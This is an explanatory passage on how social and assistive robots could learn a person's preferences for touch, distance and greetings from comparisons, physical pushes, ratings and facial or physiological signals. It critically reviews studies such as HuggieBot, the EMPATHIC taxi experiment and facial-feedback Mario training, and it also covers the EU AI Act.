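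Nine healthy adults took part. Six used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, including three who used both. The researchers used all of each person's answers to build a reference map of their preferences in each situation, then checked how well each method could reproduce that map from a few answers. With five tries per situation, the compromise reached an average correlation of 0.720 for the ankle, against 0.644 for separate learning. For the elbow, the figures were 0.526 and 0.476. Separate learning needed about eight tries to do as well for the ankle, and about six for the elbow.

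The advantage shrank as people gave more answers, and for the elbow it had reversed by 16 tries. That reversal may be partly an artefact, because the researchers built the reference maps by separate learning, and by 20 tries the elbow models were using 77 percent of the data behind those maps. In simulations where preferences in different situations were unrelated, sharing answers between them clearly made the estimates worse. So the robot shouldn't assume that what Mara wants when she is alone is also what she wants when her grandchildren are visiting.

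This analysis also used answers that people had already given, so it didn't improve anyone's walking assistance. The answers were unusually consistent because, if someone preferred a setting they had just rated lower than the other, the experimenters had them answer again until the conflict was gone. Mara's robot would have to handle contradictory answers.

Baek and colleagues let people say that two settings were equally good, which the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't. In their model, a tie is likely when the difference in reward falls within a small interval around zero. With their parameter values, someone who valued two options exactly equally would still report a tie only 55 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues recorded indifference as one vote for each option. If Mara says she has no preference, that is useful evidence, since it suggests that she values the two options about equally.

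None of these experiments tested social touch. The statistical problem is much the same, because exoskeletons press on people's bodies and users judged whether the pressure felt comfortable or helpful. But the wearers had agreed to hours of adjustment. In the ankle experiment, each person tried 101 settings at each of three speeds. A robot learning how firmly to shake Mara's hand can't put her through 303 trials, and her answers would change during them, as people's ratings of stroking do within minutes.

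### Learning from a push

A choice only ranks the options the robot has offered. If both handshakes are too firm, Mara can pick the less firm one, but her choice won't show that she wants one gentler than either. With a correction, she can ask for that directly. Tucker and colleagues let users ask for a longer or shorter step after each walk, by 10 or 20 percent of the available range. The program recorded the suggested length as preferable to the one just tried, and could give suggestions less weight than direct comparisons. In simulations with 100 artificial reward functions, adding suggestions improved the results in every version of the method.

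People can also correct a robot physically. If the robot's arm comes within 15 centimetres of Mara's face as it passes her a cup of tea, she might push it away. A conventional controller might treat the push as a disturbance, give way for a moment and then return to the planned path, so the arm would come just as close with the next cup. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated such contact as evidence about what the robot should be trying to do.

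The logic is the same as for choices. By pushing the arm, Mara has indicated that she prefers the new path to the planned one. If the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features φ, a simple way to learn from this is to change the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α [φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path)]

where α controls the size of the step. If the pushed path passes 35 centimetres from her face, the weight on distance from the face goes up. The robot then plans a wider path for the next cup, and perhaps also for a spoon or a hairbrush.

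However, a push usually changes more than one feature. If Mara's push also moved the arm 20 centimetres lower, the robot will infer under this rule that she prefers low paths, and it may start handing her things at knee height. A second push could correct that, or the robot could ask what she minded. Mara may also not have meant to correct anything; she might have stumbled and grabbed the robot for support.

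An AI can easily infer the wrong preference from a person's behavior. The hugging robot HuggieBot opens its arms when the pressure on its back drops, because people who want to leave a hug usually let go. Block and colleagues noticed that several users briefly lifted their hands to get a better grip, and the robot ended the hug when they wanted a tighter one. The designers suggest that a future version should keep hugging if the pressure quickly rises again.

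A robot should be much quicker to yield to a push than to draw lasting conclusions from it. If Mara pushes by accident and the arm stops, she loses a second or two, but a robot that waits to confirm that a push is deliberate may hold someone who is trying to get away. HuggieBot 3.0 already works in roughly this way. While closing its arms, it averages three readings from its joints so that one false reading won't stop it, but when someone leans back to leave, a single reading above the threshold is enough to make it let go. Pilot users had complained about having to lean too hard, so the designers lowered that threshold from 60 newton-metres to 20 in an ordinary embrace and 40 while the robot is making a gesture. HuggieBot uses the signal only to end the current hug, and doesn't learn from it that the person prefers shorter ones.

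### What HuggieBot's designers did with the ratings

Ratings can include a neutral point, which comparisons between greetings lack. Block and colleagues averaged ratings from 32 people, aged 21 to 60 and from 13 countries, who used a sliding scale from 0 (hate) to 10 (love), with 5 as neutral. Each person rated 16 pairings of their own action (holding, rubbing, patting or squeezing) with a response from the robot, which used the same four gestures. An experimenter watched and triggered each response because the robot couldn't yet recognise gestures by itself. People could revise their scores after feeling all four responses to an action, so the ratings were partly comparisons.

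A squeeze from the robot had the highest average rating whatever the person had done. The lowest averages were for a robot that stayed still while someone rubbed (5.2), patted (4.9) or squeezed it (4.9). If the designers had maximised the average rating, HuggieBot would have squeezed everyone every time. The cubing formula described earlier keeps some variety, which many people had liked, and 20 of the 32 had objected to a robot that always copied them. When a user simply holds on for a second and a half, HuggieBot 3.0 squeezes 57 percent of the time, rubs 22 percent, stays still 11 percent and pats 10 percent.

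Block and colleagues describe the exponent in this formula as a balance between exploring and exploiting. This is slightly misleading, because the robot doesn't use what happens after an unusual response to improve its next choice.

Sixteen new people then tested the finished robot. It now recognised gestures by itself, with an average accuracy of 86 percent, though only 54 percent for one person. In one part of the test, each person performed a different assigned gesture in each of four hugs and rated the robot's responses. The average ratings were all between 7.8 and 8.0. People also hugged the robot freely at the beginning and end of the test, and they judged the later hugs more natural, more enjoyable and more socially intelligent.

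These are good results for a hugging robot, but they don't show that the ratings from the first study made the hugs better. No group hugged a robot that always squeezed or that picked gestures at random, so nobody knows whether those versions would have scored 8 as well. The robot also ran the same program throughout, so the improvement over the session must have come from the users, who presumably got used to it. Scores for a robot that did learn from its users would rise in a similar way even if its learning were useless, so researchers would need to compare it with one that stayed the same to tell whether the learning helped.

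The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. They had volunteered to hug a robot, and over 80 percent said they enjoyed hugs from other people. Block and colleagues put the second study's statistical power at roughly 50 percent, so it had about an even chance of detecting a real effect of the size they had in mind.

The averaging is a more serious problem for Mara. Each of the 16 combinations of action and response received ratings below neutral from some people, although 14 had averages above neutral. Individual ratings varied widely, but the robot's policy used only the averages. If half the users rated a response 9 and the other half rated it 1, the average would be 5 and the robot would never use that response, even with someone who loved it.

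The designers could have applied the same formula to one person's ratings. Suppose Mara holds the robot without moving and rates its responses 3 for a squeeze, 6 for a rub, 7 for a pat and 6 for staying still. The formula would give a pat a probability of 80 percent, a rub and staying still 10 percent each, and a squeeze zero. The robot that uses average ratings would squeeze her more than half the time.

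A weakness of a personal table is that each number in it comes from a single hug. If Mara had set the slider for the pat to 6.5 instead of 7, the pat's probability would have dropped from 80 to 63 percent, because cubing magnifies small differences. She could rate each response several times, but rating sixteen combinations five times each would take eighty hugs. A model that pools data from many users could fill some of the gaps, as long as her own ratings still take precedence over the average when she says she doesn't want to be squeezed.

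## What faces, bodies and physiology reveal about feeling

Few people would be willing to rate eighty hugs, so designers would like the robot to estimate Mara's reaction from signals she gives off anyway, such as her face, voice and pulse. A sensor records the signal and a model uses it to estimate valence or arousal, but the estimate may be wrong for her.

How much a signal can teach the robot depends on how often it appears when she has the feeling and how often it appears when she doesn't. Bayes' rule combines the two:

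odds after = odds before × P(signal | feeling) / P(signal | no feeling)

Suppose Mara smiles during 20 percent of the hugs she enjoys and 5 percent of those she doesn't, and the robot starts with even odds that she enjoyed this one. A smile raises the probability to 80 percent. But if she doesn't smile, the probability falls only to 46 percent, because she doesn't smile during most of the hugs she enjoys.

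### What a wider pupil means

Pupils widen with arousal, but a study of touch found that their size didn't track how pleasant the touch was. In *Touch-induced pupil size reflects stimulus intensity, not subjective pleasantness* (van Hooijdonk, Mathot and colleagues, 2018), an experimenter brushed the backs of 28 people's right hands for 15 seconds at a time, at 0.3, 3 or 30 cm/s. After each trial, people rated how well words such as "soothing" and "irritating" described the touch. They liked 3 cm/s best, as people usually do on average, but their pupils were widest at 30 cm/s and narrowest at 0.3 cm/s.

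A robot that interpreted a wide pupil as a sign of pleasure would therefore stroke people at 30 cm/s, ten times too fast. If it interpreted a wide pupil as a sign of displeasure, it would choose 0.3 cm/s, which people also liked less than 3 cm/s.

A second experiment, with 25 new people, added strokes on the palm and measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Skin conductance also increased with speed, although on the back of the hand it didn't differ significantly between the two slower speeds. The researchers suspect that the fixed order of the strokes affected this comparison, because the slowest stroke there always followed the fastest one and people could anticipate it.

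These experiments varied pleasantness only by varying speed, so the effect of speed could have hidden a small effect of pleasure. In *Emotion Measurements Through the Touch of Materials Surfaces* (Bertheaux, Toscano and colleagues, 2020), 25 students touched twelve materials without seeing them, including sandpaper, velvet and fur. According to the review *Pupil Reactions to Tactile Stimulation*, the students' pupils first widened in surprise, then were wider for both pleasant and unpleasant materials than for neutral ones. *Choice enhances touch pleasantness* directly compared pupil size with people's ratings of touch and found no significant relationship (p = 0.149).

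So the robot may infer from a wide pupil that Mara feels something strongly, but not whether she likes it. Pupils also respond to light. The Utrecht researchers kept the brightness of their screen constant, but nobody can keep the light in a hallway constant when the front door opens.

### Heart, brain, voice and posture

Heart rate has much the same limitation. Van Hooijdonk and colleagues cite studies in which gentle skin-to-skin touch slowed people's hearts. This suggests lower arousal, but boredom is low in arousal too. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces and feelings, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) conclude that changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating, don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another.

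Brain activity reflects valence more closely. Pleasant touch activates the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps assign reward to experiences. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the way a person's EEG varied with stroking speed predicted how pleasant they found the strokes. But EEG requires electrodes on the scalp, which Mara is unlikely to be wearing when she shakes hands.

Her voice is much easier to record. Loudness and pitch reveal arousal more readily than valence, because people raise their voices in both delight and anger. Their words often show which it is. Posture and movement don't fit neatly on either scale. If Mara steps back, she probably wants more distance, but she may be making room for the robot's arms. Either way, the robot should give her room at once, as it would if she pushed it.

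### The dispute over faces

Many commercial systems treat a smile as happiness and a scowl as anger. Barrett and colleagues examined the evidence for such links in six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They required an expression to be both *reliable*, meaning people usually make it when they have the emotion, and *specific*, meaning people rarely make it otherwise. These requirements correspond to the two probabilities in the formula above.

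Durán and Fernández-Dols combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19 percent of emotional episodes, ranging from 15 to 25 percent depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32, so one accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in the other. Expected faces appeared more often than chance would predict. But most studies didn't report how often people made the same faces without the emotion, so it's largely unknown how specific the faces are to those emotions.

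People make the expected faces much more consistently when an experimenter asks them to pose, so a model trained on posed photographs might learn what people believe a frightened face looks like. Even professional actors vary in how they pose emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined their poses for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories and found moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise.

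People from different cultures can also interpret the same face differently. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Western textbooks call it fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. These studies tested how people interpret faces, so they don't show how either group's own faces move when they are afraid.

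The main evidence for regularity comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), which used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network labelled facial expressions and others labelled what was happening. For example, faces that people associate with awe appeared more often in videos of fireworks, and faces that people associate with triumph appeared more often in videos of sport. The 12 world regions compared shared 70 percent of the associations between expressions and situations. To check that the faces hadn't influenced the situation labels, the researchers repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify the situation, and the pattern held.

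The 70 percent figure measures how similar the regions are, not how accurate an emotion detector is. Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. According to Cowen and Prasad's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021), the people who labelled the training clips were not coached, because the aim was to capture how an average person would perceive each expression. The network therefore learned how expressions look to others. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues also studied perceived meaning, asking 5,833 people in six countries to imitate photographed expressions and rate what they conveyed.

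*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that varied with the emotions people experienced. This is evidence that faces carry information about feeling, but a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to what one person feels when they smile.

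The two bodies of evidence are mostly compatible. Suppose that people smile in 6 percent of moments at weddings and 3 percent of moments elsewhere. With millions of videos, researchers could reliably detect that difference in every region of the world, even though wedding guests would not be smiling 94 percent of the time. The large studies give a robot reason to count Mara's smile as evidence, but Barrett and colleagues' review gives it reason to treat that evidence as weak until it knows more about her.

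### Calibrating the model to one person

*Personal calibration* adjusts a shared model with a few labelled moments from the person it will serve. Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment*, did this for pain from heat, using skin conductance and the electrical activity of the heart. In outline, it works like this:

1. *Train a shared model on other people.* A neural network f turns each recording of a few seconds into a list of numbers. During training, the network repeatedly gets a few labelled recordings from one person and has to classify others from the same person, so it practises adapting.
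2. *Collect labelled moments from the new person.* The designers need K recordings for each class c, such as "no pain" or "strong pain".
3. *Average them.* The average for each class, called a *prototype*, shows what that class typically looks like in this person:

 p(c) = (1/K) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)

4. *Compare new recordings with the prototypes.* The system measures how similar a new recording is to each prototype. The softmax formula then turns these similarities into probabilities, with similarity in place of reward.

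Hihn and colleagues use the same principle, but their similarity measure gives extra weight to informative parts of the recording. Without any data from the new person, their system uses prototypes averaged over everyone else. For Mara, the classes might be "welcome" and "unwelcome", and the labels could come from asking her after a few greetings.

#### From autism therapy to a robot that taught itself

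Robotics researchers have long wanted to tailor estimates of feeling to the individual. In 2018, Rudovic and colleagues used attributes such as gender and culture to personalise a robot's estimates of autistic children's feelings and engagement during therapy. The need is particularly clear in that setting. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Behaviour Models*, warn that autistic children often have difficulty expressing emotions, so a robot that learns from its estimates of their feelings may learn the wrong behaviour.

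In *Continual Learning for Affective Robotics*, Churamani, Axelsson and colleagues (2022) had the humanoid robot Pepper adapt to people as it talked with them about good things in their lives. After each answer, Pepper took ten images of the person's face and generated 49 variations of each, with different levels of valence and arousal. It then used all 500 images to update a model of that person's expressions through *continual learning*, which means learning from new data without losing what the model learned before.

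Of the twenty participants, six met this version of Pepper, nine met one that responded to faces without personalisation, and five met one that followed a fixed script. People rated the personalised robot significantly higher than the scripted one for understanding how they felt. The personalised robot's significant advantages over the unpersonalised one were in ratings of "pleasant" and "nice".

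But the researchers never tested whether personalisation made the estimates more accurate. The labels on the original ten images came from a general-purpose face model, and nobody asked the participants what they were feeling. If that model mislabelled someone's concentration as displeasure, the robot would have learned to make the same mistake with that person.

#### Gains in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments do compare accuracy with and without data from the individual:

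| Task | Without personal data | With personal data | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heat levels, BioVid data | 35.49% | 40.06% | 20% |
| Four heat levels, SenseEmotion data | 41.88% | 44.08% | 25% |
| No pain or highest level, BioVid data | 85.75% | 86.25% | 50% |
| Seven acted emotions in speech | 67.5% | 75.7% | 14% |

The first three rows come from Hihn and colleagues. Calibration helped most with the middle heat levels, where there was more room to improve. With ten examples per level, almost everyone benefited on a combined measure of accuracy across the levels, but the change ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also became worse at recognising "no pain". A higher overall score wouldn't make up for that loss in a robot that has to know whether its grip is hurting someone.

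Ten examples were half of each person's recordings at a given pain level, far more than Mara would want to supply. The researchers tested the unadapted model once on all of a person's recordings but the adapted one on 500 random selections, so the comparison isn't exact.

The speech result comes from Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They recorded 800 Japanese speakers and gave a speech-language model up to seven labelled examples from each speaker. The examples were part of the model's input, like a chatbot prompt, so the model didn't need retraining. One example raised accuracy to 69.8 percent, and one for each emotion raised it to 75.7 percent. Four examples of neutral speech gave only 69.9 percent, which suggests that the model needs examples of how someone sounds when they are angry or afraid. The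 examples improved accuracy for the speakers who were hardest to read, but a large gap remained. Even with seven examples, accuracy ranged from 47.1 percent for the worst speaker to 95.7 percent for the best.

Other projects report a similar trade-off between effort and accuracy. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes a system for animating digital faces from speech, found that retraining the emotion model slightly on one to three examples per emotion worked better than giving it one neutral recording, which worked better than no calibration. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) estimated emotion from tiny eye movements. Using 1 percent of a person's data improved results by 2.3 percent, and the gains levelled off beyond 10 percent. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*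 (2026) warns that a model retrained on very few examples tends to *overfit*, learning accidents of those examples that won't recur.

None of these experiments involved social touch. A higher score means only that the model predicted its labels better. Hihn and colleagues labeled their data by how hot the device was, but the same heat can hurt some people more than others. Ihori and colleagues labeled theirs by which emotion the speakers were acting. The robot needs labels for how a greeting felt to Mara, and she is the obvious source.

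### Polite smiles and blank faces

Ihori and colleagues told their speakers to express their emotions as clearly as possible. But people often hide their feelings, such as by smiling at a disappointing present or keeping a straight face while something hurts. Psychologists call this *masking*.

A *Duchenne smile* lifts the lips, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people made this smile on purpose when they weren't happy, although many people regard it as a sign of real happiness and some researchers hoped to detect polite smiles by looking at the eyes. They also describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with other people. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted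 the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

In the example at the start of this section, Mara smiled during 20 percent of the hugs she enjoyed. If she also smiled out of politeness during 20 percent of the hugs she didn't enjoy, the robot couldn't use her smile to tell which hugs she enjoyed. A robot that didn't know this would take each polite smile as a reason to hug her again, and would give her more hugs she didn't enjoy.

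A blank face can also mislead the robot. Hihn and colleagues describe an earlier system by Thiam and colleagues that used video to distinguish the most painful heat from no heat. It was at most 67.8 percent accurate, partly because some people showed little visible reaction. Hihn and colleagues' unadapted model used skin conductance and heart signals, and reached 82.37 percent on a similar task with data from the same project. Physiology can therefore reveal a reaction that the face doesn't show. But in that experiment, the researchers already knew that the strong reactions were to painful heat. If Mara smiles during a hug while her skin conductance rises, she may be delighted or frightened, and the robot can't use the additional sensor to tell which.

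Calibration can teach the robot how reliably Mara's smile shows that she is pleased, but only if some of the labels come from a source other than her face. Her answers to questions are the best candidate, although someone who smiles to be polite may also say "that was lovely" to be polite. What she hides may also depend on who is with her. A model calibrated while she was alone with the robot could misread her when her grandchildren visit and she wants them to think she likes the robot they gave her.

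### What European law allows

A person who masks a feeling may not want a machine to uncover it. The European Union's AI Act restricts *emotion recognition systems*, defined as AI systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as someone's face, voice or pulse. Its preamble lists low reliability and lack of specificity among the reasons for concern, much as Barrett and colleagues do. The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, so a robot that only checked whether its grip was hurting someone would probably fall outside these rules.

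Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Mara's home is neither a school nor her workplace, so the ban wouldn't stop the robot from estimating her feelings. But her home may be a workplace for a paid carer who visits her, so a robot that also estimated the carer's mood could break the law.

Since 2 August 2026, anyone who deploys emotion recognition where it is legal has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. Personal, non-professional use is exempt. A care company would therefore have to inform Mara and her visitors, but Mara wouldn't have to tell her guests if a robot she had bought for herself was using it.

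The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further duties, including risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

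## Adapting behaviour to unprompted reactions

Even if the law lets the robot watch Mara's reactions, the robot still needs a rule for changing its behaviour in response. One option is to score her reactions and search for the behaviour that scores best. *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a robot that did this while it interacted with people. Over 30 minutes with each person, it adjusted six settings: how far away it stood in intimate, personal and social interactions, how much it met the person's gaze, how long it paused, and how fast it gestured.

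People tend to shift away from someone who stands too close, and to look away when they are uncomfortable. The reward function put numbers on both:

reward = −0.2 × (millimetres the person moved) + 500 × (share of the time the person looked at the robot)

If Mara moved 40 centimetres and looked at the robot 70 percent of the time, the reward would be −80 + 350 = 270. The two numbers in the formula also determine how much looking offsets movement. If she backed away by half a metre, the reward would fall by 100 points, but looking at the robot for an extra 20 percent of the time would fully offset this.

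### Finding a better direction by trial

The robot improved its settings by *policy gradient* learning, which changes a policy in small steps towards higher reward. Nobody has an equation that links the length of a pause to how much a particular person moves, so the robot had to estimate the right direction by experiment:

1. *Try ten small variations.* Each one raises some of the six settings slightly, lowers others and leaves the rest alone.
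2. *Score each variation* with the reward formula.
3. *Compare the scores for each setting.* If variations with a longer pause averaged 310 and those with a shorter pause averaged 340, shorter pauses look better.
4. *Move each setting a little in the better direction*, then repeat the process from there.

Changing several settings at once saves time because each variation provides evidence about all of them, but the evidence is noisy. If Mara turns to answer the phone during one variation, the lost eye contact counts against every change the robot was testing. Suppose that such accidents give the reward a standard deviation of 50 points, and that about a third of the variations raise a given setting and a third lower it. The difference between the two averages will then have a standard deviation of about 39 points, so the robot will often move a setting the wrong way unless the setting matters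 a lot to her. It can correct these errors in later rounds, but that takes more of her time. Akalin and Loutfi point out that people's social signals also change gradually, which slows this kind of learning.

Mitsunaga's team compared the robot's final settings with what each person said they preferred. The intimate distance ended in the acceptable range for 8 of the 12 people, the personal distance for 7 and the social distance for 10. However, the average deviation from people's stated preferences didn't fall significantly. These results only weakly support the team's conclusion that their method enables a robot to adapt to individual preferences. A robot that kept a sensible fixed distance from everyone might also have been in the acceptable range for most of them.

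The researchers excluded three more people, who neither moved nor looked away however inappropriate the robot's behaviour became. The robot received the highest possible reward, 500 points, when someone stood still and looked at it the whole time, so it could not detect that anything was wrong with how it treated these people. If we count all three as failures, the robot found an acceptable intimate distance for 8 people out of 15. Anyone who builds a robot for the public has to count them, because some customers will hide their discomfort out of politeness or fear.

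### When a stare means discomfort

One woman in the study stared at the robot more when its gestures were too fast. If someone looks at the robot 90 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, the reward rises by 150 points, enough to outweigh their backing away by 75 centimetres. So her discomfort raised the reward and pushed the robot towards even faster gestures.

The robot's mistake was to assume that looking means the same thing in everyone, so a better camera wouldn't have helped. Recommender systems, which choose what articles or videos to show people, have the same problem. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these systems apply one fixed formula to everybody's implicit signals, although the same signal can express satisfaction in one user and active dislike in another. The link from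 reaction to reward therefore has to be specific to each person, like the link from action to reaction.

The robot could learn this link from a few of Mara's answers. Suppose her reward is a weighted sum of how much she moves and how much she looks at the robot, with weights the robot doesn't know. It asks her which of two conversations was more comfortable. She moved equally in both, but looked at the robot 60 percent of the time in the first and 90 percent in the second. If she preferred the first, the robot should lower its estimate of the weight on looking, using the same kind of update it made when she pushed its arm away from her face. After several such answers the estimate may become negative, and the robot will treat her stares as a reason to slow down. It can then learn from her gaze in later conversations without asking about each one.

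### Paying people to care about a taxi

Researchers can also learn what reactions mean by giving people a stake in something measurable. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed 17 people a simulated taxi that earned them $6 for each passenger it picked up and lost them $1 for each roadblock and $5 for each parked car it hit. Each person started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 per session to lease the taxi. The taxi switched at random between driving towards passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which provoked plenty of reactions. The researchers told viewers that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that the recordings would train a machine, so viewers had little reason to exaggerate.

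The researchers knew from the payments what each event was worth to the viewer, so they could label the viewer's face with a reward. They first tested whether people could read the rewards from faces. Six researchers watched recordings of the viewers alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects by how much each seemed to earn. Their rankings had an average *Kendall's tau* of 0.209, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, −1 is a reversed one and guessing averages 0. This means they put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best judge scored 0.569, or 78 percent of pairs, and was the only one who did significantly better than chance after correction for testing six people. One judge scored below zero.

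The researchers then trained a neural network on measurements of facial movements and head motion. For each event, the network estimated the probability that the viewer had just seen a gain of 6, a loss of 1 or a loss of 5. The system started with equal probabilities for the six possible rankings of the objects and updated them after each event, much as the robot updated its belief about Mara's type. On recordings the network hadn't trained on, the system ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). However, the network had trained on other recordings of the same people, and the system tended to do badly on people whom the human judges had found hard to read.

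Smiles made up a large share of the viewers' expressions that the researchers marked by hand, but they didn't correlate strongly with gains or losses. A system that counted every smile as praise, as several earlier ones did, would have learned little from them. Frowns and nods were more informative. The two kinds of loss produced similar reactions, even though one was five times as large as the other. So a robot that reads faces may fail to tell a mild dislike from an extreme one, as may a robot that only observes choices.

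#### New viewers and a new task

In an informal live test, 10 new people watched a taxi that changed its behaviour in response to their faces. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in 9 of the 10 sessions. In 7 sessions, it ended up favouring rewards that led to the best behaviour, but with high confidence in only 3. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to test unpaid friends at home. These friends had less reason to care how the taxi did, so a proper experiment might have produced better results.

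The network also transferred to a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm sort drink cans from other objects. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for each wrong item. The network scored how positive their faces looked during eight different sequences of movements. Cui and colleagues averaged these scores across viewers to rank the sequences, and the ranking correlated with the actual earnings (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). The network could transfer because its only input was the viewer's reaction, so it didn't depend on whether the task involved taxis or cans.

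That result is encouraging, but a robot in Mara's home would have only Mara to watch, so it couldn't average out the peculiarities of her face. The network also mapped faces to rewards the same way for everyone. Cui and colleagues expect that training it for a particular person would work better, but they didn't test this. A designer also couldn't easily use their payment method for touch, because while money can make people want a taxi to find passengers, paying Mara to be hugged wouldn't make the hug feel better.

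### Which event caused the reaction?

When a person frowns, a robot has to work out what they are reacting to. The robot may have said hello, rolled forward and opened its arms within the last few seconds. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem, and it becomes harder when the delay before people react varies.

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone developed for learning from human feedback, divides the credit between recent actions. Suppose that f(x) describes how likely a delay of x seconds is. If the robot performed an action from time s to time e, and the feedback arrived at time t, the action's share of the credit is

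c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t − e to x = t − s

Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the delay has the right length for that action to have caused the feedback. Suppose Mara's reactions take between 1 and 3 seconds, with every delay equally likely. The robot started opening its arms 4 seconds before she frowned, finished 1.5 seconds before, and then spoke until she frowned. Opening its arms gets 75 percent of the credit because it fits delays between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and speaking gets the other 25 percent. If the robot treats a frown as a reward of −1, it records −0.75 for opening its arms and −0.25 for speaking.

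The formula makes sense for button presses, which people make after they have seen something, but people also react before an event when they can tell what is about to happen. In the taxi recordings, reactions clustered between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. If Mara winces while the robot is opening its arms, she may be dreading the hug rather than objecting to the open arms. In that case, a robot that linked reactions only to earlier events would count the wince against the wrong action.

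The best version of Cui and colleagues' network used only the viewer's facial reactions from the event onwards, so it left out any anticipation and could evaluate an event only after a delay. The task also made it easier to match reactions to events, because the taxi usually drove for a few moments between collisions or pick-ups. When the researchers tried to predict a value for every step, such as how good the taxi's latest move was, the network never did better than always predicting the average. They suspect that consecutive steps could have nearly identical recordings of the face but very different labels.

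A robot could more easily tell which of its actions bothered someone if it did one thing at a time and then waited. For example, it could say hello, pause for 4 seconds, and only then open its arms. The pauses would make it slower and possibly rather eerie, and they wouldn't help it tell whether the person was frowning at something on television. Cui and colleagues' viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing to watch except the taxi or the robot arm, while people at home usually have something else to do.

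### Training Super Mario with a face

Trainers often stop pressing buttons as a session goes on, so researchers have considered using their facial expressions as feedback instead. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) asked visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. They recruited 561 people aged 6 to 72 and kept the data from 498. For up to 15 minutes, each visitor pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad while a camera recorded their face.

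The researchers told some visitors that Mario would also learn from their expressions. Some visitors, including half of the groups told this, saw a leaderboard comparing their Mario with those of relatives or friends in the room. A neural network then classified the feedback as positive or negative from the two seconds of video around each key press. Guessing would be right about half the time. The network was 66 percent accurate for visitors with neither condition, 70 percent for those told about expressions, 73 percent for those with a leaderboard, and 78 percent for those with both. The researchers tested it on people it hadn't trained on, without calibrating it to them.

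Visitors who thought Mario was watching them exaggerated their expressions, which made their faces easier to read. The 66 percent figure is therefore closer to what a robot could expect from unprompted reactions, though even the visitors behind that figure were deliberately judging Mario. Key presses also helped the network by marking when each visitor made a judgement. A robot relying on Mara's face alone would first have to detect that she was reacting to it.

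Processing the video live was too difficult, so the Marios learned only from key presses during the experiment, and Li and colleagues simulated learning from faces afterwards. They replaced the key presses in each visitor's recorded session with the network's guesses. In the first three groups, the simulated Marios did only slightly better than Marios that learned from random feedback. In the group where the network was 78 percent accurate, they scored about 10, while a perfectly accurate network would have brought them to about 20.

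Li and colleagues describe these scores as close, although one is twice the other. Both are low for a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level. This is partly because many visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, which earns the most points, and then tried to teach him tricks that earned none. Marios that learned from the original key presses could recover from this, but those that learned only whether each judgement was good or bad could not. The original data gave more weight to some judgements than others, so the researchers suggest that a network should estimate how strong a reaction is as well as whether it is positive.

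### Faces and brain signals since 2025

Later researchers have looked for signals that are easier to detect than a slight frown. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), people wore a camera on their neck that filmed their chin from below. One model reconstructed their expression from this view, and a second model used the reconstruction to detect when a robot had made a mistake. The second model outperformed models that used ordinary video and generalised especially well to new data from the same person.

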